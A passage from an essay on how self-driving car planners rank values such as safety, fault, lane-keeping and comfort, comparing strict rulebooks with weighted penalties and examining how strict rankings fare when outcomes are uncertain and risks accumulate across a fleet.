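Rule augmentation adds a new rule below all the others, where it can only break ties. Censi and colleagues mention "do not scare farm animals" as one of the rare rules that full coverage would require. If someone inserted this rule above lane-keeping, a car could cross a lane line that the old rulebook kept it behind. A legislature that discovers an important new rule therefore can't safely add it without reopening the order and checking what changes.

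These operations could let legislators set some priorities and manufacturers add the rest. Censi and colleagues think that regulation, not engineers, should fix the priorities that concern safety and liability, after an informed public discussion. Slutsky's example, in the account from Iowa State University, is a law that puts avoiding harm to humans or property first but does not rank staying in lane against keeping away from the kerb. A company could order those two as it liked, provided that both stayed below avoiding harm.

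The example also shows that a short law can leave a lot undecided. If harm to humans and harm to property form one rule, enough damaged property could outweigh an injury, and whoever writes the formula decides how much is enough. The definitions of lower-priority rules matter too. In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) changed one rule so that it checked whether the centre of the car, rather than its whole body, was on the correct side of the road. The priorities stayed the same, but the change reversed or altered 69 of the rulebook's preferences between paths. If a law fixes the order of the rules but not how they are scored, two companies could follow it and still build cars that behave very differently.

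### Strict ranking or weights?

Wongpiromsarn objects to weighting because it makes safety one more factor to trade off, and because a single total hides how the car reached its decision. She also objects to dividing goals into hard constraints, which the car must satisfy, and soft ones, which it may sacrifice. When a pedestrian steps out and both braking and swerving may hurt someone, no option satisfies a hard constraint against harm, and the software can only report that the problem has no solution. In a rulebook, even the top rule is a score to minimise, so the car can still choose the lesser harm. Yet she also says that safety should be "a hard limit that the system never crosses", which is hard to reconcile with her objection to hard constraints.

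Record-keeping can partly answer her complaint about concealment. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by engineers at the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, describes a weighted planner that records how far it broke each rule in every cycle. An investigator could use this record to see which rule was broken. The record would not show whether the weights were justified, but a strict ranking also needs justification.

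A strict ranking can make the lower-ranked values seem more influential than they are. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* that, when lower scores are better, a path that scores 3.005 on the top rule and 100 on the next beats one that scores 3.006 and 2. When scores can take any value, two imperfect paths will almost never tie exactly, so the lower rules will almost never matter. A company could publish a list of twelve ranked values even though the first one or two decided nearly every conflict.

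Halder and colleagues address this by rounding the scores into steps, which also lets weights reproduce a strict ranking exactly. In their example, a car approaches a broken-down vehicle. Avoiding a collision comes first, making progress second and staying in lane third. Collision is scored 0 or 1, lost progress from 0 to 6, and lane violation from 0 to 3. They multiply these scores by 32, 4 and 1 respectively.

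| Path | Collision (×32) | Lost progress (×4) | Lane violation (×1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes and returns to its lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Passes but does not return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Gets furthest but does not return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stays in lane and makes little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Hits the vehicle | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The worst lane violation scores 3, so it can never outweigh one step of progress, which is worth 4. The worst scores for progress and lane-keeping add up to 27, so together they can never outweigh a collision, which scores 32. Differences within a step don't affect the score. The path that gets furthest comes third because its extra progress is too small to reach the next step. Halder and colleagues consider this an advantage, since exceeding a speed limit by half a kilometre per hour is hardly better than exceeding it by one, but someone has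 to decide where each step begins.

If scores are not limited to fixed steps, no fixed set of weights can preserve the ranking of the rules in every case. In the example of 3.005 against 3.006, a weight of 1,000 on the top rule makes the difference worth one point. The lower rule differs by 98 points, so the weighted sum picks the wrong path. A weight of 100,000 would correct this case, but it would fail if the difference on the top rule were a thousand times smaller.

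The shape of the penalty matters as well. Suppose a car saves time worth 10 points for every metre it cuts into a safety margin. If the penalty is *w* points per metre, cutting in by *v* metres changes the total by *wv* − 10*v*. Once *w* is above 10, the best choice is not to cut in at all. Many planners square the violation because this makes the calculation easier. The change is then *wv*² − 10*v*, which is lowest at *v* = 5/*w*. With a weight of 1,000, the car cuts in by 5 mm. A larger weight makes the intrusion smaller but never removes it.

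Five millimetres would not matter on most roads, but the general result is more of a problem for anyone who promises a strict ranking. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) prove it for several levels of rules in *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC*. Their proof covers convex problems, in which any blend of two possible plans is also possible. Driving as a whole is not convex, because blending a plan to pass a van on the left with a plan to pass it on the right can produce a collision. A planner can therefore apply the result only to small adjustments around a given path.

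They also tested the usual practice of making each weight much larger than the one below, as in 100:10:1. In nine of the eleven kinds of scene for which they could calculate weights that matched the strict ranking, those weights were close to equal. Each weight has to be large enough to cancel what the car would gain by breaking that rule, and making it ten times the next weight does not ensure this. In one part of the analysis, comfort needed a weight of about 89, and the usual practice gave it 10. Correct weights were also typically out of date by the next planning step. A company that wants a strict ranking is therefore better off programming one, or using steps, than relying on large weights.

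### Should fault come first?

Censi and colleagues also use a rulebook to decide which vehicle the car should hit. They split the collision rule in two, and rank avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding collisions that others cause. In their simulated test, two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 metres ahead, both moving slowly towards the car. One is correctly in the oncoming lane, and the other is driving the wrong way in the car's lane. The car is travelling at 9.5 metres per second (21 mph), can slow by only 3.5 metres per second each second, and will hit one of them.

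Swerving gives the car more distance in which to slow down, so a single rule based on impact speed makes it hit the driver in the oncoming lane. With fault ranked first, it stays in its lane and hits the wrong-way driver harder. (The limit on braking does a lot of the work here. At twice that rate the car would stop about four metres short of both.)

One argument for the fault-based answer is that the driver in the oncoming lane did nothing to create the danger, so it seems unfair to transfer it to her for a slightly gentler crash. A car that stays in its lane is also easier for other people to predict. Companies have a less admirable reason to like this order, since it reduces their liability.

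The ranking causes problems when it is strict. Suppose a motorcyclist comes round a bend on the wrong side of the road. The car can scrape the mirror of a parked van at low speed, which would be the car's fault, or hold its course and probably kill the motorcyclist, which would be his own fault. A planner that ranks avoiding fault first would hold its course. But avoiding a trivial at-fault collision should not take priority over avoiding a serious blameless one. The motorcyclist made a mistake, but he did not forfeit his life, and an insurer can pay for the mirror.

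Putting severity strictly first would also be too crude, since a tiny difference in impact speed could make the car hit the blameless driver. A better rulebook would divide harm into broad bands, such as death or serious injury, minor injury, and property damage, and consider fault only when both options fall in the same band. The car would then scrape the mirror to save the motorcyclist. In nuTonomy's test, a car that braked at once in its lane would slow to about 9 mph before impact, so both crashes might well fall in the same band, and the car would then stay in its lane.

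"Fault" would still need a careful definition, because a small child who runs into the road causes a collision without being to blame for it. The planner would also have only a fraction of a second to determine who was at fault, which may take courts months.

Some evidence suggests that people care who caused a problem even when nobody is hurt. In one scene that Chang and colleagues examined in ScenicRules, several pedestrians walked close to the car. The default rulebook favoured moving away to restore a safe distance, but most of the people who judged the scene preferred the car to hold its course. The researchers attribute this to the pedestrians having caused the closeness, and suggest that future rulebooks record who started a violation. This preference is weak support for ranking fault above severity when someone may die, because it concerns only personal space.

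### Speed, accuracy and human judgment

A ranking is useful only if the car can apply it before the situation changes. The obvious method is to find the best score on the top rule, then the best score on the second rule without worsening the first, and so on down the list. This method is exact, but each rule adds another calculation.

Halder and colleagues compared this method with their stepped score on 1,750 simulated scenes from CommonRoad, a collection of traffic scenarios for testing planners. They wrote twelve requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "always stay in the lane" or "eventually reach the scheduled position", which also measures how far a trajectory falls short. Avoiding collisions came near the top, followed by making way for ambulances, and punctuality came last. (Staying in lane ranked above giving way at junctions, which many driving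 instructors would dispute.)

The older, rule-by-rule method found no solution in 51.3% of the scenes and took 4.9 seconds on average in the others. The stepped score took 0.38 seconds, and where both methods worked, the results were almost equally good. The failure rate probably exaggerates the rule-by-rule method's weakness, because Halder and colleagues ran it by sampling trajectories and discarding any that missed the best score on a higher rule. Their own planner, on the same workstation, would also have been too slow for a real car, because 0.38 seconds is longer than its time step of 0.2 seconds.

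The Torc planner is much faster. It plans ten times a second, using nine families of rules in four tiers: safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency. On 150 scenes recorded by Waymo, in which simulated traffic reacted to the car, each calculation typically took 28 milliseconds, and the slowest took 5.74 seconds. With a time limit, after which the planner used its best answer so far, the slowest took 104 milliseconds. However, the planner does not guarantee that the ranking will be followed. It uses widely separated weights and squared penalties, and Hajieghrary and colleagues say that a big enough gain in a lower tier can outweigh a violation in a higher one.

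On sixteen safety and traffic rules, the planner's average compliance was within 0.04 percentage points of that of the human drivers in the recordings. But its compliance was 2.9 points lower than theirs for keeping off surfaces where a car should not drive and 2.3 points lower for speed limits, mostly in scenes where it departed furthest from the human driver's path. The planner had no specific term for twelve of the 25 rules used to grade it, including stopping at stop signs and yielding at crosswalks. It placed collision avoidance in the top tier but following distance in the bottom one, below passenger comfort.

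One planner follows its ranking exactly, after rounding, but is too slow, while the other is usually fast enough but follows its ranking only approximately. Both were tested in simulations that gave the software the location of every object.

ScenicRules instead tests whether a reasonable ranking agrees with human judgment. Its 19 rules could be ordered in more than 10³⁵ ways, so Chang and colleagues sorted them into seven groups and ranked the groups. They tested five groups on an existing set of 92 scenes in which people had compared pairs of possible paths. Safety-critical rules came first, then rules for staying on the correct part of the road, and then the groups for wider safety margins, predictability and precaution.

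The rulebook, a readable list of priorities, agreed with the majority preference 80.9% of the time, almost as often as a machine-learning model trained on the same kind of data (82.3%). The typical person agreed with the majority only about 84% of the time, so perfect agreement was unlikely. When the researchers chose the best order for each scene separately, keeping safety-critical rules on top, agreement rose to 86%. They scored those orders against the same preferences they had used to choose them, so 86% is an upper limit for this set of rules, not an estimate for new scenes.

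### Logical plans and changing contexts

*Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) proposes an alternative to rulebooks for programming an order of values into robots in general. A designer writes each value as a statement that a plan makes true or false, such as "the robot never harms a human", and sorts the values into levels of priority. The planner compares two plans at the highest level where they differ. In one version, a plan wins only if it satisfies every value at that level that the other plan satisfies, plus at least one more. In another, the plan that satisfies more values at that level wins.

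They define a moral conflict as a situation in which no plan satisfies every value, and they sort these conflicts by source. Some arise only from a particular starting point, some from how the robot's actions work, and some from logic alone. Only values that conflict through logic alone would fail Marcus's test for consistent rules.

Grandi and colleagues rank the robot's own goals against its values using a number they call its "degree of morality". At 1, the goals come before all the values, and at higher numbers more levels of values come before the goals. For a robotaxi whose goal is to complete the trip, this number would determine what the car may sacrifice to get there. They recommend limiting the number's range so that a goal can never override safety. The method has two drawbacks for driving. It assumes that the robot knows its surroundings and exactly what each action will do. It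 also treats each value as simply true or false, so it cannot distinguish a gentle bump from a fatal crash unless the designer writes separate values for them.

Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, think the order of values should change with the context. Engineers already specify which roads, weather and speeds a self-driving car can handle safely. Rakow and colleagues would have them also specify which values take priority in each setting and when the car must hand the decision to someone else. AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025), by the same researchers, gives the example of a passenger on her way to an important meeting, for whom arriving on time may matter more than saving energy. On a leisure trip the order might be reversed. In some settings the two may be incomparable, in which case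 the car would ask the passenger or the fleet's operator. Safety could still rank above comfort in every setting.

A car has no time to ask anyone what to do when a dog runs into the road, so designers have to find such conflicts between values in advance. Rakow and colleagues suggest simulating them and showing the results to the people affected. Cyclists, for example, might report that a car passing at a legal distance still intimidates them, perhaps because of noise or spray that the designers had not considered. This is a sensible way to improve a ranking, but it is so far an untested design proposal.

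Some changes to the order are easy to defend. An ambulance on duty may put progress above staying on the correct side of the road, and a car with failing brakes should give distance a higher priority. But each new context gives the software another chance to misidentify the situation, and after a crash a company could argue that a different order had applied. If every situation had its own order, little of the standard would be fixed in advance, and the result would be close to Dancy's particularism. The safest compromise is probably to keep the highest values in the same order everywhere and vary only the order of the lower ones.

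### When a neural network proposes the path

Hajieghrary and colleagues note that it is hard to see how a neural network trained on driving data treats each rule. Engineers can still apply a ranking of values to the trajectories the network proposes.

The simplest way is to have the network generate several trajectories and use the ranking to select one. If one trajectory squeezes past the van and another crosses the line, a rulebook that ranks clearance first will select the one that crosses the line. But the car can only follow a trajectory that the network has generated. If the only options are squeezing past at 20 mph or at 25 mph, the car will squeeze past at 20, even if waiting would be better. Engineers can reduce this risk by always including a few standard options, such as braking in lane.

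A separate checker can also reject trajectories that break an important rule, and the checking layer in Waymo's cars works roughly this way. Like a hard constraint, a checker that can only accept or reject gives no way to choose when every trajectory fails. It then needs a ranking or a fixed fallback, such as an emergency stop.

Engineers could instead train the network to follow the ranking by penalising violations. Reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, normally requires a single reward, so engineers would again face the difficulties with weights. The network may also learn the ranking imperfectly and depart from it in situations that training did not cover.

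A ranking can also be used to test a driving system that doesn't use one itself. Chang and colleagues tested a learned driver and a simple rule-based one in simulation, searching for conditions in which each would break a set of ranked rules. They scored violations from 0 to 1, giving more weight to higher-ranked rules. In common scenes with pedestrians, the learned driver did slightly worse, averaging 0.16 against 0.12. In near-accidents involving pedestrians or cyclists, reconstructed from California collision reports, it did better, averaging 0.11 against 0.27. Neither driver resembles a commercial robotaxi, and the search was designed to find failures, so these figures don't measure how often robotaxis break rules on the road. But they show that a regulator could grade a learned driver against a public ranking without understanding how it works inside.

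None of these methods would correct mistakes in perception like those in the Tempe and San Francisco crashes.

Little is publicly known about what rankings, if any, cars now on the road use. In 2019 Censi and colleagues reported that nuTonomy's production code used about 15 rules, and estimated that fully covering the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200. They also warned that their published examples were simplified and might not represent the company's products. Torc describes its planners as research prototypes. Outsiders cannot determine from Waymo's general description of its software which value would take priority in a conflict.

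Watching self-driving cars does not reveal how their priorities are built in. Chang and colleagues describe a video in which a scooter rider falls in front of a Waymo car, which swerves left and almost enters the oncoming side of the road. In another, a Tesla drives into the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. They interpret the first as putting collision avoidance above lane-keeping and the second as putting comfort above staying on the correct side of the road. But a strict ranking, a heavy penalty for collisions or a network trained on human driving could each produce the Waymo car's swerve, and the Tesla's software may have treated the puddle as a hazard rather than a discomfort. To find out, an investigator would need the company's rules and a record of the options the software evaluated.

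## Does a strict ranking still work when outcomes are uncertain?

Suppose a dog runs out in front of a self-driving car. The car can save it by braking hard, but there is a one-in-a-million chance that the jolt will injure a passenger. If human safety strictly outranks animal life, and driving on would endanger nobody, the car has to hit the dog, even if the worst possible injury were a bruise and there were a hundred dogs. Leon Sütfeld, a cognitive scientist who has studied such choices in virtual reality, raised this objection to strict rankings in 2017 in The Christian Science Monitor's *Should a self-driving car ever run people over on purpose?* He thinks categorical rules often fail to produce reasonable decisions in complex situations.

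Hitting a dog is dangerous for people too. Suppose it carries a two-in-a-million chance of injuring someone, compared with one in a million for braking. A car that strictly ranks people above animals would brake, but only because braking is safer for people. If the chances were reversed, it would hit the dog. The dog's life would affect the decision only if the risks to people were exactly equal, which is rare.

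### How small a chance should count?

Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised this problem for theories that forbid certain acts whatever the consequences. In their example, a skier is about to cause several deaths and someone could save the victims by killing him, but it is unclear whether he is endangering them on purpose. Anyone who accepts an absolute ban on killing innocent people has to decide how likely the skier's innocence must be before the ban applies. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argued that every strict ranking faces the same difficulty.

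If a strict ranking counts any chance of harm to the higher value, the lower values almost never matter. Nearly every trip exposes somebody to a danger that would not exist if the car stayed parked, so a car that put safety strictly above getting passengers to their destinations would almost never drive.

If the ranking applies only when harm is certain, it hardly ever applies, because little on the road is certain. A car could then take a 99% chance of killing a pedestrian if doing so saved enough dogs.

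The natural compromise is to disregard risks below a threshold. With a threshold of one in a million, the car could brake for a dog when the chance of injuring someone was 0.9 in a million, but not when it was 1.1. Huemer objects that this rule can allow each of two acts but forbid doing both. Suppose the car brakes for one dog in the morning and another in the afternoon, with a 0.9-in-a-million chance of injuring someone each time. Each risk is below the threshold, but the chance of injuring someone at least once is about 1.8 in a million, which is above it.

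This violates a principle that Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If it is right to do A whether or not you do B, and right to do B whether or not you do A, then it is right to do both. The "whether or not" matters because some acts interfere with each other. For example, cutting either of two wires might defuse a bomb, while cutting both would set it off. The decisions about the two dogs don't interfere with each other in this way.

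Limiting the ban to intended harm would let a car brake for a dog, since braking isn't meant to hurt anyone. But hardly any road injuries are intended, so a safety rule with that limit would be useless to a carmaker.

### A hundred million manoeuvres

For a carmaker, the problem of the two dogs is much bigger. If the threshold is one in a million for each manoeuvre, and the fleet performs 100 million manoeuvres, the rule permits up to

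100,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 100 expected injuries.

"Expected" here means the average over many fleets like this one. Most manoeuvres would carry far less risk than the threshold allows, so the real figure should be lower. But if they all came close to the threshold, somebody would almost certainly get hurt even though every manoeuvre complied with the rule. A hundred million is a plausible number for a company like Waymo, whose cars have driven more than 200 million miles.

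The total risk allowed on a trip also depends on what counts as one manoeuvre. If a threshold of one in a million applies to each ten-second stretch, a 20-minute trip has 120 stretches and may carry a total risk of about 120 in a million. If it applies to each five-second stretch, the trip has 240 stretches and may carry about 240 in a million. An engineer who shortened the planning period from ten seconds to five would therefore double the risk allowed on the trip.

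A threshold doesn't depend on what the risk achieves, either. A hundred injuries might result from saving 100 million dogs, or from making 100 million stops slightly smoother. Many people would accept a tiny risk of injury to save a dog but not to make a stop slightly smoother.

Applying the threshold to the whole series of acts instead would allow the car to brake for the first dog but not the second. Huemer thinks this fails for any policy that covers many cases. Suppose courts convicted defendants only when the chance of their innocence was a thousandth of the permitted limit. Over millions of trials, they would still almost certainly punish someone innocent, so the rule would forbid having courts. It is also unclear whose acts belong in the series. If each jury counted only its own members' past verdicts, a defendant's fate could depend on how many trials the jurors had served on before.

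A more promising reply sets a limit on the risk to each person. If the 100 expected injuries are spread evenly over 100 million people, each person's risk is only one in a million. But traffic does not spread risk evenly. If 1,000 robotaxis pass a school crossing guard on each of 180 school days, and each pass carries a one-in-a-million risk of injuring her, she has about a one-in-six chance of injury every year. The limit would therefore have to apply to a person's total risk from all encounters with the fleet, not to each encounter separately.

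Even then, a limit on the risk to each person could not be the only limit. Huemer imagines a soldier who can end a war in two ways. He can shoot one man, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant, or he can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. A limit of 10% per person would forbid the shot but permit destroying the city, because each inhabitant has only a 10% chance of living in the city the computer picks. The soldier also has to consider how many people will be harmed in total.

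### Ignoring very small risks

Some philosophers defend strict rankings by letting people ignore sufficiently improbable outcomes, which Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, calls "discounting". Lee-Stronach (2017) develops a version of this strategy in *Moral priorities under risk*, which he later included in his thesis, *Morality Under Risk* (2018). In his example, a public official must decide whether to raise the speed limit for self-driving cars. Passengers would enjoy the extra speed, but more pedestrians might die. The official believes that no amount of enjoyment could justify a death.

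Part of Lee-Stronach's reply is that a strict ranking does not need infinite values. If a death counts as infinitely bad, any option with some chance of causing one has an expected value of minus infinity, so all such options rank equally. Martin Smith illustrates the absurdity of this in *How to Model Lexical Priority*. A patient will die without treatment, and the doctor has three drugs that would cure him. The chance of a fatal reaction is 20% with the first, 1% with the second and one in 100 million with the third. The doctor should obviously choose the third, but all three have the same expected value.

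Lee-Stronach therefore gives each outcome two finite scores, one for safety and one for passenger satisfaction. The official calculates the expected value of each score and considers satisfaction only if the options tie on expected safety. In one case, there is a 5% chance that pedestrians will be careless, which would lower the safety score by 1,000 points under the higher speed limit and by 2 points under the current one. The expected losses are 50 and 0.1 points, so she keeps the current limit, even though both options carry some risk of deaths.

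This works for the case of the three drugs, but not for the case of the dog. To show why, Lee-Stronach changes the numbers so that raising the limit would make pedestrians so alert that the chance of carelessness fell to 0.1%, while keeping it would leave the chance at 45%.

| Option | Chance of carelessness | Safety points lost | Expected loss | Expected loss after the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
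| Raise the limit | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 | 0 |
| Keep the limit | 45% | 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The official has to keep the current limit because 0.9 is less than 1, even though there is a 99.9% chance that raising it would not reduce safety. Lee-Stronach proposes ignoring any possibility that is far less probable than the most likely one. With a cut-off at odds of 1 to 99, the official ignores the 0.1% chance of reduced safety and raises the limit.

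The cut-off changes the answer by ignoring the worst outcome. On Lee-Stronach's numbers, raising the limit does more harm to safety on average, and an official should not overlook a one-in-a-thousand chance of a loss 500 times as large. A cut-off at odds of 1 to 99 would be reckless for a car, since the planner would disregard any death with a probability below about 1%.

Lee-Stronach thinks the cut-off should vary with the situation. In each case, the right one is whichever does most for safety when people follow it as a rule, with passenger satisfaction only breaking ties. This makes sense for officials, who have limited time and would decide badly if they investigated every far-fetched danger. It makes less sense for a carmaker, who has years to choose the rule and whose software can calculate expected harm as easily for small probabilities as for large ones. If safety alone determines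 the cut-off, the dog's life still has almost no influence on where it is set. The car would save the dog only if a policy of ignoring such small risks happened to make people safer.

Lee-Stronach also has an answer to the problem of combining small risks. Suppose the chance that pedestrians are careless on weekdays is small enough to ignore, and so is the chance that they are careless at weekends, but the chance that they are careless at either time is not. He says the official must first decide whether she cares about the risks to particular groups, such as children at weekends, or about the chance that anyone will be harmed. Once she has decided, the cut-off gives consistent results.

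This consistency creates a problem for a fleet. If the company considers the risk to each pedestrian separately, every risk may be small enough to ignore, and the calculation leaves out 100 injuries. If it considers the chance that the fleet will injure somebody, that chance is close to 100%, so it never falls below the cut-off and the lower values stop counting again. Lee-Stronach suggests that when a risk is spread evenly over a population, an official may care only about whether the harm happens to anyone at all. A carmaker's position seems closer to that official's.

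Martin Smith proposes a different test for which risks to ignore, based on how abnormal an event is rather than how improbable. An event is abnormal, roughly, if it would need a special explanation. A new tyre bursting under braking is abnormal because something must have gone wrong with the tyre. But if a sensor misses one pedestrian in a million through random noise, the error is rare without being abnormal. On this view, risks of abnormal events do not add up to a risk the car must consider, because the occurrence of at least one of them is no more normal than the most normal of them.

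This removes the inconsistency and gives a sensible answer for sensor noise. But burst tyres could injure 100 people a year across a large fleet, and a carmaker should not ignore them just because each case would still need its own explanation.

Later in his thesis, Lee-Stronach explores another approach, which caps the total value of the lesser good. Suppose saving one dog is worth 1 point, a second adds half a point, a third a quarter, and so on, so that no number of dogs is worth more than 2. If an injury to a person subtracts 10 points, no number of dogs can outweigh a certain injury. Yet the car may brake for a single dog whenever the chance of injuring someone is below 10%.

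Lee-Stronach admits that this approach is especially vulnerable when risks accumulate. With the same numbers, if the fleet brakes for 1,000 dogs with a 1% chance of injury each time, every stop looks worthwhile on its own because it risks 0.1 points to gain 1. But together, the stops cause 10 expected injuries, worth 100 points, to save dogs worth less than 2 points in total. Smith objects that the approach also gives different weight to the same benefit for different people, since the millionth person cured of a headache counts for much less than the first. In the fleet example, the thousandth dog saved likewise counts for much less than the first.

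### Deriving a threshold from dominance

A threshold can seem arbitrary, for example when it forbids a risk of 28% but allows one of 27%. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney tries to derive a threshold from a principle that is very hard to reject. One option "stochastically dominates" another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The second ticket dominates the first because both have a 50% chance of paying at least $1, but only the second can pay $2. Choosing the first would be irrational, even though it would turn out better if the coin landed heads.

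Tarsney applies this to a man who has tickets for a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house that afternoon. If he did promise, keeping the promise would be better than any ordinary benefit, and breaking it would be worse than any ordinary loss. If he didn't, going to the game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5. When the chance that he promised is exactly 50%, the options compare as follows.

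| Chance that the result is worth | At least 5 | At least 20 | As much as a kept promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painting | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| The game | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Painting is always at least as likely as the game to reach any given level, so it dominates. Below 50%, the game is more likely to be worth at least 20, so painting no longer dominates. The 50% threshold follows from the ranking and the dominance principle, so nobody has to choose it.

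A 50% threshold is far too high for a car, though. If driving on counts as fulfilling a duty whenever braking would have hurt someone, the same reasoning rules out braking for the dog only when the chance of injuring a person is at least 50%. It would allow the car to brake despite a 40% chance of hitting a cyclist. Dominance is better suited to identifying choices that nobody could defend than to setting a safety standard. Tarsney also replies to the problem of combining risks, but calls this reply "intuitively imperfect".

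Huemer's own solution is to give up the strict ranking. If injuring a person for certain is a reason of weight W against an act, then a probability p of injuring someone is a reason of weight p × W. Suppose an injury is 100,000 times as bad as the death of a dog. The car should then brake for a dog if the chance of injuring someone is below one in 100,000. Millions of stops create no paradox, because if each one is worthwhile under this weighting, so are all of them together. However, some number of dogs now outweighs an injured person. Many people will dislike that, but anyone who accepts a one-in-a-million threshold already accepts up to 100 expected injuries to save 100 million dogs.

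### Rulebooks with risk limits

Engineers have arrived at thresholds by a different route. An ordinary rulebook scores an outcome once everybody's movements are known, but a planner has to choose before it knows whether a pedestrian will step into the road. In March 2026, Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, extended the method to cover this. Each rule gets a way of measuring risk and a threshold, and a trajectory's score on the rule is

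max(risk − threshold, 0).

A trajectory whose risk is at or below the threshold scores zero, and a riskier one scores the amount by which its risk exceeds the threshold. The rulebook then compares these scores in the usual order of priority.

Engineers can measure the risk in several ways. The expected value is the average violation, weighted by probability. The worst case is the largest possible violation, however unlikely. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average violation in a chosen share of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 1%.

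Wongpiromsarn's example shows how much the choice matters. A car travelling at 15 metres per second (34 mph) approaches people walking on the pavement 25 metres ahead. If it keeps its speed, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that someone will stumble or wander into its path. If it slows down gently, the chance rises to one in a hundred, because some pedestrians will think the car is letting them cross. The violation is the square of the speed at impact, which is 225 if the car keeps its speed and 175 if it has slowed.

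| Measure of collision risk | Keep speed | Slow gently |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0.225 | 1.75 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 22.5 | 175 |
| CVaR, worst 0.1% | 225 | 175 |
| Worst case | 225 | 175 |

If the car keeps its speed, only a tenth of the worst 1% of outcomes involve a collision, so their average is 22.5. If it slows, all of them do. Keeping speed therefore does better in the top two rows, and slowing does better in the bottom two. Here the expected value gives the better answer, because the slower car would still hit a pedestrian at about 30 mph and would be ten times as likely to do so. The worst case ignores probability, so using it with a threshold of zero again means that any chance of harm counts.

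The car could instead brake hard and stop just in time, or keep its speed and move a metre out of its lane to leave room. Neither option carries any collision risk in this example. The rulebook ranks avoiding collisions first and lane-keeping second, with traffic flow and passenger comfort below them and unranked against each other. If every threshold is zero, the car brakes hard, because only this avoids both a collision and a lane violation. It would brake this hard whenever people were walking beside the road.

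Thresholds prevent this. If the lane-keeping rule tolerates a metre, moving over scores zero on every rule, so the car moves over to pass the pedestrians. If the collision rule instead tolerates an expected violation of 0.3, keeping speed scores zero on every rule, so the car does not slow down. Similarly, a safety threshold of one in a million would let the car brake for Sütfeld's dog. Braking would score zero on safety, and if driving on did too, the car would choose between them using the rule about animals.

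A threshold can also let the car take a risk it could avoid. If both of these tolerances apply, keeping speed and moving over both score zero, even though keeping speed carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting a pedestrian at 34 mph and moving over carries none. Wongpiromsarn proves that any trajectory within all its thresholds counts as optimal. Engineers could break such ties by adding the remaining collision risk as the lowest-ranked rule, which would make the car move over.

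*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, September 2026) provides a way to search for the best driving policy under these rules. The method takes the rules in order of priority and, at each step, keeps every policy whose risk is within the threshold. If there is none, it keeps those that exceed the threshold by the least. If it runs out of computing time, it returns the best policy found so far and a guaranteed limit on how far that policy could be from the best possible score on each rule. Wongpiromsarn tested it on a simulated car merging onto a highway, using CVaR for collisions, braking by the car behind, following distance and comfort.

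### A risk limit for the whole fleet

Risk-aware rulebooks let lower-ranked values count, but a threshold on each trajectory still has the fleet-scale problem. Lee-Stronach proves in *Morality, Uncertainty* that if a theory forbids acts solely because their riskiness exceeds a fixed limit, but permits some risks, people can perform enough permitted acts that together they are as risky as a forbidden one. This holds whether the limit is on the probability of harm, the expected harm or some other statistic, so replacing a probability with CVaR does not help.

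The proof does not strictly cover rulebooks, because they compare the available options and forbid none of them outright. But the same arithmetic applies. If a threshold allows a one-in-a-million chance of injury, 100 million manoeuvres at that risk would be expected to cause 100 injuries, yet each manoeuvre would score zero on safety, as if it carried no risk.

The best solution is probably to set a risk limit for the whole fleet and use it to decide how much risk each manoeuvre may carry. Wongpiromsarn's September method evaluates policies, and mathematically a policy could cover everything a fleet does in a year. A regulator could allow, say, 10 expected injuries per 100 million manoeuvres. The company would then have to keep the average risk to one in ten million, but it could accept a higher risk to save a dog and only a much lower risk to make a stop smoother. To divide up the allowance,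 engineers would have to weight the values by deciding how much risk each benefit was worth, so the ranking would be strict only above the limit.

A regulator should set the limit as a rate rather than a total. If every company were allowed 10 expected injuries a year, a company with a tenth as many cars as another could let each car take ten times the risk on the same street. This is a version of Huemer's problem with the juries. A rate gives a pedestrian the same protection whichever company's car is approaching, but the number of injuries will grow with the fleet, so the regulator should still ask whether the total is acceptable.

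Either kind of limit requires engineers to estimate very small probabilities. If they simulate a manoeuvre three million times without an injury, they can be about 95% confident that the true chance of injury is below one in a million, but only if the simulated people behave like real ones.

The choice of risk measure matters in a different way for a fleet. Suppose a fleet makes 100 million manoeuvres a year, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing an injury. The fleet will average 100 injuries a year, and even the worst 1% of years will average fewer than 130. Now suppose instead that each year there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a faulty software update will injure 100,000 people. The expected number of injuries is again 100 a year, but the worst 1% of years will average 10,000.

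This second kind of risk is unique to automation, because human drivers do not all develop the same fault overnight. Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017) note in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* that millions of cars are likely to use the same algorithms, which magnifies the effect of any bias in them. Expected value is a reasonable measure for ordinary manoeuvres, but a company about to update every car at once should also consider unlikely but severe outcomes.

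## Which moral theory should supply the standard?

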